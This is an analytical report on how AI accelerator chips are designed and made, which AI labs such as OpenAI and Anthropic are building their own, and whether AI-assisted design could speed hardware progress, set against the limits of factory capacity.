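# AI labs' own chips and AI-assisted chip design: the early evidence and what it could change for hardware progress

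## How an AI chip is designed and made

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which are called merchant chips because Nvidia sells them to any buyer. Google, by contrast, designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own data centers. In-house chips like these are usually application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one kind of work well but aren't meant for general use.

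Companies that build the leading AI models have begun to follow Google in designing their own chips. In June, OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, announced its first chip, an accelerator named Jalapeño, and reported that its own models had sped up parts of the design. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed in August that it has a chip team too. If AI can make chips better or bring them out sooner, hardware progress (the yearly improvement in computation per dollar and per watt) could speed up. How much it could speed up depends on where the time and money in a chip project go.

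### The workload

A chip project starts from the work the chip must do. Jalapeño is designed for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A language model handles text as tokens, each roughly a word or less, and inference has two phases that strain different parts of a chip.

In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It fetches the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory and applies each one to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic per fetch. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again and read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which grows with the text. Ma and Patterson (2026) describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic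 and decode as limited by memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

Google's Ironwood TPU can do 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 7.37 trillion bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in the same package, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). To keep all its arithmetic units busy, the chip must therefore do about 626 operations for every byte it reads. Decode for a single user involves only one to two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

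Suppose the model has 100 billion weights of one byte each. Reading them all takes Ironwood about 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so during decode the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs the same 14 milliseconds of reading but about 87 milliseconds of arithmetic, and now the memory waits. (This ignores the KV cache and assumes peak rates throughout, so real chips are slower on both counts.)

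Operators narrow the gap by batching, using one reading of the weights to produce the next token for many users. On these numbers, the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads at around 300 users if each user's KV cache didn't also have to be read separately. How much each phase depends on arithmetic or memory therefore varies with use. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found in its modeling that prefill becomes sensitive to bandwidth when the prompt is as short as 64 tokens, and that decode becomes more limited by arithmetic when batches are large. Very long prompts also make prefill more dependent on memory.

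A designer has to choose one point in this space, and the choice is fixed once the chip is made. In general-purpose accelerators, arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that on Nvidia's GPUs, 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. In January 2026 they wrote that no GPU or TPU existed solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its eighth TPU generation into chips for training and chips for inference. In *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, the industry analyst Bajarin (2026) takes this as a sign that training and inference now need different hardware.

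### The front end

Thirteen steps follow the workload, from planning to volume production, according to Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) in *The EDA Primer*. The best single source on how long they take is *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), by the same three writers at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their figures for leading process nodes come to 12–24 months from the first code to the finished design. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 3-nanometer process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A Reuters story from February 2025, published by The Edge Malaysia as *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, gives a second estimate for the factory stage.

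| Stage | Who does the work | What comes out | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload analysis and architecture | Architects, usually at the company that will use the chip | Block diagram; targets for speed, power and area | Outside the published ranges |
| Logic code and its verification | Logic designers and a larger group of verification engineers | Frozen code | 8–15 months for verification |
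| Physical design | Layout engineers, often at a design partner | Layout file for the factory | 4–7 months |
| Manufacture and packaging | The foundry and packaging firms | First chips | 2–6 months |
| Bring-up | Hardware and software engineers from both companies | A working chip and its software | 6–12 months more if the chip needs a second run |

Architects decide how many multiplication units the chip gets, how much memory sits on the chip and how wide the links between the parts are. They simulate many combinations before settling on one. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Jalapeño keeps the weights in a grid of arithmetic cells while the data streams past them, and each core has its own nearby slice of HBM. Both choices save energy by moving less data.

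Logic designers then write the chip's behavior as register-transfer level code, or RTL, nearly always in the language SystemVerilog. The code specifies what each small on-chip store holds and what happens to that data on every clock tick. Although RTL looks like a program, it describes circuits that all run at the same time. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large modern chips is custom logic, and the rest is mainly licensed blocks such as memory controllers and standard data links.

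Verification, the check that the design does what its specification requires, takes more effort than writing the code. Engineers build a test program around the design, feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the results with a reference model. For smaller blocks with strict rules, they can also prove mathematically that no input will break a given property, though the proof software handles wide arithmetic poorly. They also load the RTL onto emulators, which are large machines full of reprogrammable chips. An emulator runs at about 50 megahertz, a thousand times faster than simulation in software, which is fast enough for other teams to start up an operating system before the chip is made. Kundojjala and colleagues report that a flagship AI chip occupies emulators for 6–12 months.

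According to Wong and colleagues, verification teams cover the first 90% of test cases quickly but can spend weeks writing tests for odd situations in the remaining 10%, relying on people who remember what went wrong on earlier chips. Estimates of verification's share of a project range from 60% to 70%. When the tests meet their targets and no serious bugs remain open, the team freezes the RTL, which marks the boundary between the front end and the back end of the flow.

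### The back end, and one small circuit

Physical design turns the frozen code into a layout of placed and wired circuits. It begins with logic synthesis, in which software translates the RTL into a network of logic gates chosen from the foundry's catalog. Other software proves that the network and the RTL behave identically. Engineers then assign regions of the chip to its large blocks, and the tools place the gates, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. Final checks cover timing, power and the foundry's geometric rules. Engineers can have to return to earlier steps, for example to change the gates or even the RTL when a signal arrives too late.

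Throughout this stage, the team trades performance against power and area, for example when designing a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. In the simplest circuit, each column waits for the carry from the next lower column, so the top column may wait for 63 steps. A faster circuit treats columns in groups. A group produces a carry if its upper half does, or if its lower half does and the upper half passes it along. One small cell applies that rule to two neighboring groups, and a tree of these cells covers all 64 columns in six levels.

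Engineers can build the tree in several ways. *PrefixAgent* (2025), a paper on automating the choice, cites designs by Sklansky (1960), Kogge and Stone (1973), and Brent and Kung (1982). The counts below follow from each design's structure.

| 64-bit adder | Carry cells | Cells on the longest path | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column by column | 63 | 63 | Very slow |
| Brent–Kung | 120 | 10 | Four levels more than the fastest |
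| Sklansky | 192 | 6 | One cell has to drive 32 others |
| Kogge–Stone | 321 | 6 | Most cells, and many long wires |

More cells take up more area. They also draw more power, because each gate and wire has to charge or discharge when it switches. But switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19%. A circuit with time to spare can run at a lower voltage, so the larger, faster adder sometimes uses less power overall. The slowest path on the chip sets the clock. If that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock cannot exceed 5 gigahertz. An adder might as well be small unless it is on that path, where it should be fast.

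An accelerator repeats its arithmetic cells so many times that small savings in each cell add up. Each of Ironwood's main arrays is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, or 65,536. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a design 5% smaller yields 5% more chips from each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.

### What software did before language models

Nobody has laid out such a chip by hand for decades. Into the 1970s, technicians used knives to cut each layer of a circuit out of red film. Electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips, gradually replaced this manual work. The largest jump came in 1987 with Design Compiler, the first commercial tool for logic synthesis, from the American firm Synopsys. Before it, engineers chose and connected gates themselves. Today three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold more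 than 85% of the market, and their tools handle synthesis, placement, routing, timing analysis and rule checks. Kundojjala and colleagues date the end of manual design to the 65-nanometer node. At 3 nanometers, a layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 rules.

Chip designers have also used machine learning. Synopsys' DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run a design through the design tools hundreds of times with different settings to look for the best balance of power, performance and area. This search does not require a language model. Cadence counted more than 1,000 tape-outs with Cerebrus by early 2025.

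People still chose the architecture, wrote the RTL, planned the tests and worked out why tests failed, all tasks that have no simple score. Going by the durations above, this work takes well over half of the schedule, and much of it is reading and writing code. The fair comparison for any AI-assisted design is a design by a team that already has all of these tools.

### The factory and after

Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process. The foundry first produces a mask set, which SemiAnalysis' *The dark side of the semiconductor* compares to a group of stencils. The most advanced processes use more than 60 patterned layers, each with its own mask, and every new design needs a new mask set. The wafers then go through thousands of steps.

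Sources differ on how long this takes. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and 3–4 months for fabrication in another, while the Reuters story gives about six months to a finished chip. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different steps, such as packaging, and partly because a customer can pay for priority and save several weeks. Packaging joins the processor to its HBM on a common base, and both packaging and HBM have been in short supply.

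During the next stage, bring-up, engineers power up the first chips, look for faults and work around them in software where they can. Others write and tune kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of a model on the accelerator. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues. A small fix may change only some of the wiring layers, but a larger one means repeating much of the design flow and usually buying a full new mask set. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a second manufacturing run, or respin, costs $50–100 million and causes a delay of 6–12 months.

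Some chips work the first time. Synopsys' *From Concept to Tape-Out* reports that the startup SiMa.ai went from RTL to tape-out in 18 months and that its first version had no bugs. Synopsys' *Neuchips Creates AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months* says such chips often take three to four years. Both accounts come from the company that sold the tools, and vendors do not publish case studies of late chips, so 18 months is probably a good result rather than an average one.

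Mass production takes even longer. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports a plan to make small prototype quantities of Jalapeño in late 2026 and reach full output in the first half of 2028.

### What "designing your own chip" means

A company can have its own chip without doing most of these steps itself. Usually, the customer decides what the chip should do and designs some or all of the logic, a design partner carries out the physical design and supplies circuits that are hard to get right, and a foundry manufactures the chip. Broadcom, an American company, is the design partner for many in-house accelerators. Jon Peddie Research's *Broadcom's 100B custom silicon bet* contrasts it with Nvidia, which sells finished merchant chips, while Broadcom designs chips jointly with its customers and coordinates their production at TSMC. Broadcom lists high-speed data links, HBM interfaces and connections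 between dies among the blocks in its custom designs, and a newcomer would need years to develop these.

Jalapeño follows the pattern. OpenAI provides the architecture, Broadcom the silicon implementation and networking, and the manufacturer Celestica the boards and racks. Amazon has its own chip designers, Annapurna Labs, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that they too get support on the Trainium accelerator from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

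How much the partner does varies widely. Bajarin distinguishes between firms that run almost the whole program, including computing circuits, packaging and networking, and firms that do only the back end. Their gross margins range from the teens to the mid-50s, in percent, which reflects how differently customers value the two jobs. Large customers tend to keep the architecture and pay others for whatever is scarce or risky. Some license the design software and run the full design flow themselves, as SiMa.ai did, an approach the industry calls customer-owned tooling.

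This division affects what a lab's AI models can speed up. The lab can use them on its own architecture and code immediately, but a partner with its own tools and habits usually handles the back end.

### What one design costs

Most of the cost of a new chip comes before the first unit ships, and published estimates of the total are rough. The Reuters story cites industry sources who put the cost of one version of an ambitious chip at $500 million, and perhaps twice that with the software and surrounding hardware. The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) repeats the $500 million figure, but it is also a Reuters story, so it adds little independent support.

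The other common source, the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS), estimates that a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). For 3 nanometers, IBS has published two figures: $650 million (Semiconductor Engineering, *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*) and $590 million, which ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes as a maximum.

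These estimates have tended to fall over time. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compared two editions of them and found that the figure for the 16/14-nanometer generation had dropped from about $310 million to $106 million in four years. A similar discount would bring the 2018 estimate for 5 nanometers from $542 million to around $280 million. The article also notes that real projects always reuse circuits and software from earlier chips, and it cites the startup Innovium, which built its first chip on $150 million. The published numbers are still the right order of magnitude for the most advanced designs, according to the article. A few hundred million dollars is probably the safest estimate for a 3-nanometer accelerator, and a company's first attempt would fall towards the upper end because it would have little to reuse.

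Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the mask set accounts for about $40 million of that, so most of the money goes to engineers, software, licenses and computing time. The buyer of a merchant chip pays a share of the seller's design costs in the price. A company that designs its own chip pays the full design cost, so the amount per chip depends on how many it makes. A $500 million design adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, and $500 if it makes a million.

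## Which AI labs are designing chips, and whom they have hired

Designing one chip costs about $500 million, so it makes sense only for a company that runs AI on a very large scale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are each on at least their second generation of chips. Among the companies that mainly build models, OpenAI has working samples of its first chip, while Anthropic has a team but has not announced a chip. Much of the early news about these two programs came from unnamed sources, and some of it remains unconfirmed.

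### OpenAI

OpenAI's program dates from 2024. SemiAnalysis, whose analysts visited OpenAI's labs this summer, puts the start of design work in the middle of that year and tape-out about 16 months after the first hires, which would be late 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for more than 18 months, so the partnership is probably slightly older than most of the team. OpenAI's own figure of nine months covers only the time from initial design to tape-out.

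Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, leads the effort. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Ho had helped lead Google's TPU program and that the OpenAI team had 40 people, twice its size a few months earlier.

On October 13, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of accelerators. Companies now measure such deals by the electricity the hardware will draw, and 10 gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. OpenAI would design the accelerators, and the two companies would develop the surrounding systems together, using Broadcom's Ethernet networking. Broadcom was to start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the deal had no investment or stock component, unlike its agreements with Nvidia and AMD. A week earlier, OpenAI had agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD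 processors, so it was not planning to rely on its own chips alone.

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño on June 24, 2026, with engineering samples already running models in the lab at the intended speed and power. It planned initial deployment by the end of the year, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of gigawatt-scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners "beginning in 2026". OpenAI was more modest with reporters, telling Axios that it expected the real volume to come in 2027 (*OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*). By late August, it expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. SemiAnalysis wrote the same week that OpenAI would have nothing beyond engineering samples for some time. The schedule Hertz reported, with full output in the first half of 2028, is consistent with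 these slower estimates. Deployment by the end of 2026 therefore means a few first systems, and Jalapeño will probably contribute little to OpenAI's total computing power before the second half of 2027.

In August, OpenAI said it was deep in development on a second chip and beginning to plan a third. Each chip takes two years or more from planning to volume production, so releasing a new one every year or so requires overlapping the projects. But the second design was well advanced before the first chip had served any customers, so most lessons from daily use can't be applied until the third.

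Jalapeño doesn't train models, but OpenAI is considering chips that would. Nvidia remains a key partner for now, especially for training, and Ho says OpenAI also needs AMD and the chip startup Cerebras as suppliers. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño. Ho told Axios it was hard to imagine selling the chip to anyone else because "we have so much need for it."

### Anthropic

Anthropic's program is about two years newer. In April 2026, Reuters cited three sources who said the company was exploring chips of its own. They said the work was at an early stage, with no dedicated team or specific design, and that Anthropic might still decide only to buy chips. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment. The same week, Anthropic signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs.

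Around the start of July, The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip. Talks are some way from a contract, and much of the physical design can't be done until Anthropic has chosen a foundry.

Anthropic first publicly acknowledged its chip project on August 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, a spokesperson told Business Insider that Anthropic would design hardware and models together so that Claude could run faster and more efficiently. Hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central. SiliconANGLE speculates in *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) that the chip will probably be for inference, like Jalapeño.

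Anthropic's job listings give more detail than its statement. In its listing for silicon engineers, Anthropic (2026) sought people in eight fields, from front-end design and verification to packaging, at salaries of $320,000 to $485,000. Each hire would be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface". A second listing, Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, describes a "partner-heavy program by design", in which outside firms provide chip design services, licensed circuits, manufacturing and packaging. Anthropic says it has taken "design authority" over the hardware, which in practice means it decides what the chip does and holds its partners to that.

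One sample project in the engineering listing is to set up the front-end tools from scratch and then hand regular releases to an ASIC partner. Another is to run quick trial layouts of a critical block in-house and report the results to the architects. So Anthropic apparently intends to write at least some of the RTL itself and leave much of the physical design to a partner, while doing enough layout work to learn early whether a design would be too big or too slow.

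The company also expects its engineers to use Claude for the "code-like parts" of their work, which could include reviewing RTL, sorting through cases that tests have not yet covered and checking specifications for contradictions. In the listing, Anthropic asks for honest reporting on what Claude did and did not do, which suggests that the company did not yet know in August how useful Claude would be. SiliconANGLE found a related listing for work on simulated environments in which Claude can learn to check chip designs, especially by mathematical proof (formal verification). If that works, the chip project will also improve Claude's training.

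Two notable hires at Anthropic are Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip program, and Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom chip program who ran its TPU business until 2022. The Next Web read Chan's move as a sign that Anthropic was going from exploration to development. Anthropic announced Salek's hiring on August 21. He joined its compute team and reports to James Bradbury, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). The story credits him with the first seven TPU generations. The seventh, Ironwood, only came out in 2025, so his credit for it presumably refers to its early development.

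### Anthropic's estimate of the time saved

Anthropic's chip work came up in November as the company prepared for a stock-market listing. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*, the original report, describes the company finding out how much of an advantage its models give it in a field that is new to it. *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计*, a short account from the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, reports that Anthropic told investors at recent meetings about a 15-person chip design team that uses Claude for engineering and design. It also reports that Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude shortens chip design time compared with the traditional workflows at Nvidia and AMD.

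EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) notes that the comparison uses estimates of how Nvidia and AMD work, not measured times from equivalent projects. Neither account quantifies the time saved.

This is weak evidence for a general speedup, even if the engineers are right about their own work. Some of them may know the usual schedule from working at large chip companies, but they could easily misremember it by several months in either direction. Nvidia's schedules also include work that a newcomer's first chip may not need, such as supporting many kinds of customers and remaining compatible with years of older software. Anthropic had no dedicated team in April, so by November the project was at most about seven months old. The engineers could have timed individual tasks by then, but not a whole chip, and most delays in a chip project come late.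 The audience also matters, because investors deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company would like to hear that its model is good at designing chips.

A better test would be to have similar teams design the same block with and without the model, or to publish planned and actual dates for each stage. Anthropic asks for honest reporting in its listing, which suggests that it may be collecting some of this information internally.

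### Google's longer record

Google has been designing its own AI chips for longer than any other lab. It began using its first TPU in its data centers in 2015 and reached the seventh generation ten years later, averaging a new one about every 20 months. The first TPU only did inference, and Google added training with the second. OpenAI has also started with inference. Both companies probably did so because inference is a narrower job than training, and a company that already serves a popular product knows exactly what that job involves.

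After more than a decade, Google still works with Broadcom on TPUs and has TSMC make them, so OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do without partners soon, however good their models become at writing RTL. Experience seems to have given Google regular new chip generations and control over the architecture, more than independence from partners.

Google also has outside customers for its TPUs, including Anthropic, which develops and runs Claude partly on them. Google can therefore spread the cost of each design over its customers' use as well as its own. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, so it has to recover the whole cost from its own use. This may not matter much at OpenAI's scale, but it would for a smaller lab.

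### The other programs

Fortune reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were building custom chips to hedge against Nvidia's dominance, and that Microsoft planned to rely more on its own chips, made with Broadcom. The table combines such reports with the companies' product announcements and labels plans known from the press "Reported".

| Company | Chip | Purpose | Partners and process node | Status |
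|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Inference | Broadcom and Celestica; TSMC, 3 nm | Samples running; first systems planned by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | No chip announced | Probably inference | Reported talks with Samsung | Team confirmed in August 2026 |
| Google | TPU, eighth generation | Separate chips for training and inference | Broadcom; TSMC | Successor to Ironwood |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Training and inference | Marvell and Alchip have supported the Trainium line; TSMC, 3 nm | Available to cloud customers since December 2025 |
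| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Inference | TSMC, 3 nm | Announced in January 2026 |
| Meta | Iris | Meta's own AI work | TSMC, 5 nm, for the 2024 generation | Reported plan for production in September 2026 |
| xAI | Reported "Terafab" project at Tesla | – | – | Reported in July 2026 |
| Baidu | Kunlun M100 | Inference | Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit | Announced in November 2025 for 2026 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu 810E | Training and inference | T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit | Announced in January 2026 |

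The project listed for xAI is at Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs. The Information's *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026) puts its cost at $55 billion. That is about 110 times the usual estimate for designing one advanced chip, so the plan almost certainly includes factories, as its name implies. This would make it a different kind of project from OpenAI's or Anthropic's, with far more money going to manufacturing than to design.

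The Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba have had chip units for years. US export controls largely keep Chinese companies' AI accelerators off TSMC's advanced processes, so these companies have a stronger reason than American ones to develop their own chips, but fewer places to have them made. The chief executive of the French lab Mistral has said the company is considering developing its own chips, according to The Next Web.

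### Why the companies want their own chips

The companies' stated reasons are mostly about efficiency. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that designing more of the stack would let the company serve more AI with greater efficiency. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with Lorica (2026), Ho similarly argues that controlling more of the hardware could lower the cost of inference and improve performance. Anthropic, in its listing, calls hardware one of the most direct levers on "capability, cost, and reliability". Supply shortages and dependence on Nvidia feature more in press coverage, though OpenAI's statements about making compute "more abundant" also suggest a concern about supply.

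Cost is the easiest of these to quantify. If an in-house chip does the same work as a merchant chip and costs $10,000 less to buy, a $500 million design pays for itself after 50,000 chips. That isn't many for a company planning gigawatts of hardware. But the calculation assumes that the chip works, arrives on time and gets good software. A late chip has to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling by then.

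Designing the chip and the model together can also save money. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a merchant accelerator whose memory doesn't quite match a model's needs. If it has slightly too much, the buyer pays for memory that sits idle, and if it has slightly too little, the model has to be split across more chips. A lab that controls both the chip and the model can adjust either one. OpenAI says Ho's team designed Jalapeño around the operations, memory traffic and usage patterns of OpenAI's models.

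Models change faster than chips, which limits how far co-design can go. A team that fixes a chip's architecture in 2025 cannot know which model the chip will run when it reaches full output in 2028. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it describes Jalapeño as able to work with all language models. SemiAnalysis, after seeing the chip run several open models, rejects the common claim that OpenAI built it specifically for its own models. OpenAI's gains from co-design are therefore likely to be a good knowledge of how people use language models in general and the freedom to adapt future models to the chip.

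Reuters and Bloomberg both present Anthropic's interest in chips as a response to shortages. Designing its own chip gives a lab a claim on factory capacity that doesn't go through Nvidia, which is valuable to the lab even if the world gets no more chips. But a new design adds no capacity. Jalapeño, for example, needs the same 3-nanometer production and the same kind of scarce memory as the merchant chips it would replace. Anthropic's reported talks with Samsung would be an exception if they led to production on lines that other AI companies are not already filling.

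An in-house chip also gives a buyer leverage in negotiations. Hock Tan told Axios that companies wanting to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU". Tan has an interest in saying so, since Broadcom sells the alternative, but the reasoning holds for any large buyer with a single dominant supplier. A credible chip program can lower the price of Nvidia's chips before it produces anything in volume. Design partners face the same pressure. In *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, Liu (2026) expects Anthropic's move to affect its hardware purchases and possibly shift orders among the firms that help design custom chips. The Next Web overstates the case when it calls an Anthropic chip an option that the company "controls entirely", because Anthropic would still depend on a foundry and on the partners named in its own listing.

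### What the size of the teams shows

The labs' chip teams are very small for the job. Anthropic's 15 people have to cover the eight fields in its listing, about two per field. If verification took its usual 60–70% of the effort, it would occupy nine or ten of them and leave five or six for everything else. OpenAI had 40 people in early 2025, still a small team for a company about eight or nine months from sending a flagship chip to the factory.

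At the midpoint of the salary range in Anthropic's listing, 15 engineers would cost about $6 million a year before stock and benefits, just over 1% of the usual $500 million estimate for a chip design. Even if Claude made each of them several times as productive, most of the spending would still go elsewhere, including to partners, licensed circuits, design software, emulators and masks. Either the team will grow a lot or, as the listing suggests, other companies' engineers will do most of the work.

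This makes headcount a poor measure of what AI adds. A 15-person team that produced a competitive accelerator would also have relied on engineers at the design partner, the people who designed the licensed blocks and the foundry's staff, so its size alone would exaggerate the gain in productivity. Even before today's models, SiMa.ai, a small company with good tools and outside help, needed only 18 months to develop its chip.

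Ho and Salek both came from Google's TPU program, and Chan came to Anthropic from OpenAI. Anthropic wants candidates who have personally contributed to chips that shipped, and it asks applicants for its program manager role for at least eight years of experience and an account of where an earlier schedule slipped. Both labs are confident in their models, but they have still paid for experience in the parts of the work where mistakes are expensive and rarely described in text a model could learn from. People with this experience are scarce, and when one lab hires them from another, the industry gains no designers. AI assistance could do more for the pace of hardware progress if it let less experienced engineers do some of this work, but neither lab is hiring as though it can count on that yet.

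## Three views of what AI-assisted design will change

OpenAI's hardware leaders and the startup Ricursive Intelligence expect a loop in which better chips lead to better models, which help design better chips. Several industry analysts think factories limit the pace of hardware progress, however fast the design work goes. Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect research effort to go to software first, because software improvements don't need a factory.

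### Better chips, better models, better chips

When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, it described the loop as a flywheel. Cheaper computing allows more training and serving, which leads to more capable models and better products. The products bring in revenue, which OpenAI spends on the next generation of infrastructure. Most of this would apply to any company with efficient data centers, but AI models also help to improve the hardware that later models will run on.

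One of OpenAI's two claims about that help concerns speed. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with shortening the rounds of design, measurement and verification. Richard Ho likewise says in the interview with Lorica that AI helped compress parts of the cycle to nine months. He expects better tools to make expert teams much more productive, a more cautious prediction than that AI will replace them.

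The other claim is that AI can improve the quality of designs. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman described the method on OpenAI's podcast in October 2025. It was to take components that people had already optimized and "just pour compute into it", and the model found further ways to shrink them. Brockman didn't think any of these were "ones that human designers couldn't have come up with". They were already on the experts' lists with about 20 other items, and the experts would have needed another month to reach them.

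A month is a modest saving, but designers have to stop optimizing when the schedule runs out. A team that gets through more of its planned optimizations before tape-out ends up with a better chip, even if people came up with all of them. OpenAI says this happened with Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits, where AI's improvements let the team fit more computing power into the chip without missing its deadline.

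By November, OpenAI was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. If that works, the gains will also reach merchant chips, which would help hardware progress in general but reduce the advantage of in-house chips.

Ricursive has the more ambitious version of this view. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded the company in 2025. They had earlier created AlphaChip at Google, a system that learns to place a chip's components by trial and error, though other researchers dispute how well it works. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, sums up their pitch as cutting chip design from years to weeks. "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us," Goldie said in The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026). Peddie reports that by January 2026 investors valued the company at $4 billion, though it had fewer than ten employees.

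The founders gave their reasoning in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, one of their investors. Mirhoseini mainly argues that chips take longer to develop than models, which limits how closely the two can be designed together. If the chip cycle were much shorter, designers could adapt each to the other. The resulting chips would provide more useful computing, so the next generation of models would arrive sooner and could help design the next chip.

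Goldie and Mirhoseini also want many more companies to have their own chips. TSMC made "fabless" chip companies, which have no factory, possible. Ricursive wants to do the same for "designless" companies, which would order custom chips without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. A large fall in design costs could therefore matter even if the best chips got no better. Ricursive plans to start by selling to existing chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD.

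The founders don't expect language models to do all this. Mirhoseini said much of chip design has little to do with language or code. One block of a chip can involve a graph with millions of nodes to place and connect. Ricursive intends to build specialized systems for such problems and train them mostly on synthetic designs, because public designs aren't very useful and it wants to keep each customer's data private.

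The founders have also called chip design the bottleneck in computing for AI, but their case for this is weaker. Asked about it in an interview, Goldie replied that neural networks had existed for decades but weren't very effective until powerful chips arrived. That is a good reason to think computing power matters, but it doesn't show that design is scarcer than factory capacity. The mismatch argument is better, though faster design would solve only part of the problem. Jalapeño's reported schedule leaves more than two years between tape-out and full output, so even if OpenAI had designed the chip in a day, its architecture would be over two years old when production reached full output.

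### Factories set the pace

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is among the analysts who see manufacturing as the main limit. *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026, covers the three big bottlenecks of logic chips, memory and power. Patel expects the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, to be the tightest constraint by 2030. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarizes his position: chip factories, more than power or data centers, will limit AI in the long run.

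Patel's most interesting evidence is the price of old chips. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, costs a cloud company about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and it typically rented for around $2 an hour in 2024. Patel had seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. One would expect the rent to fall to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027, because each new Nvidia generation does three or four times as much work for at most twice the price. His explanation is that buyers can't get enough of the new chips, so an old one is worth whatever they can earn by running today's models on it.

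Wccftech's *TSMC is the de facto brake on the AI buildout* reports a similar argument from the business newsletter Stratechery, that cloud companies ultimately bear the risk of too little TSMC capacity, through lost revenue.

These arguments are about the supply of chips in general, but they also apply to AI-assisted design, because a lab that finishes its design early still needs wafers, memory and packaging. On the published dates, Jalapeño will take about 45 months from the start of work in mid-2024 to full output. Eliminating the nine months from initial design to tape-out would shorten the program by only 20%. Negele's *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* studies the steps after tape-out for this reason. It argues that the time from tape-out to mass production determines how strongly gains in computing power can feed back into further gains.

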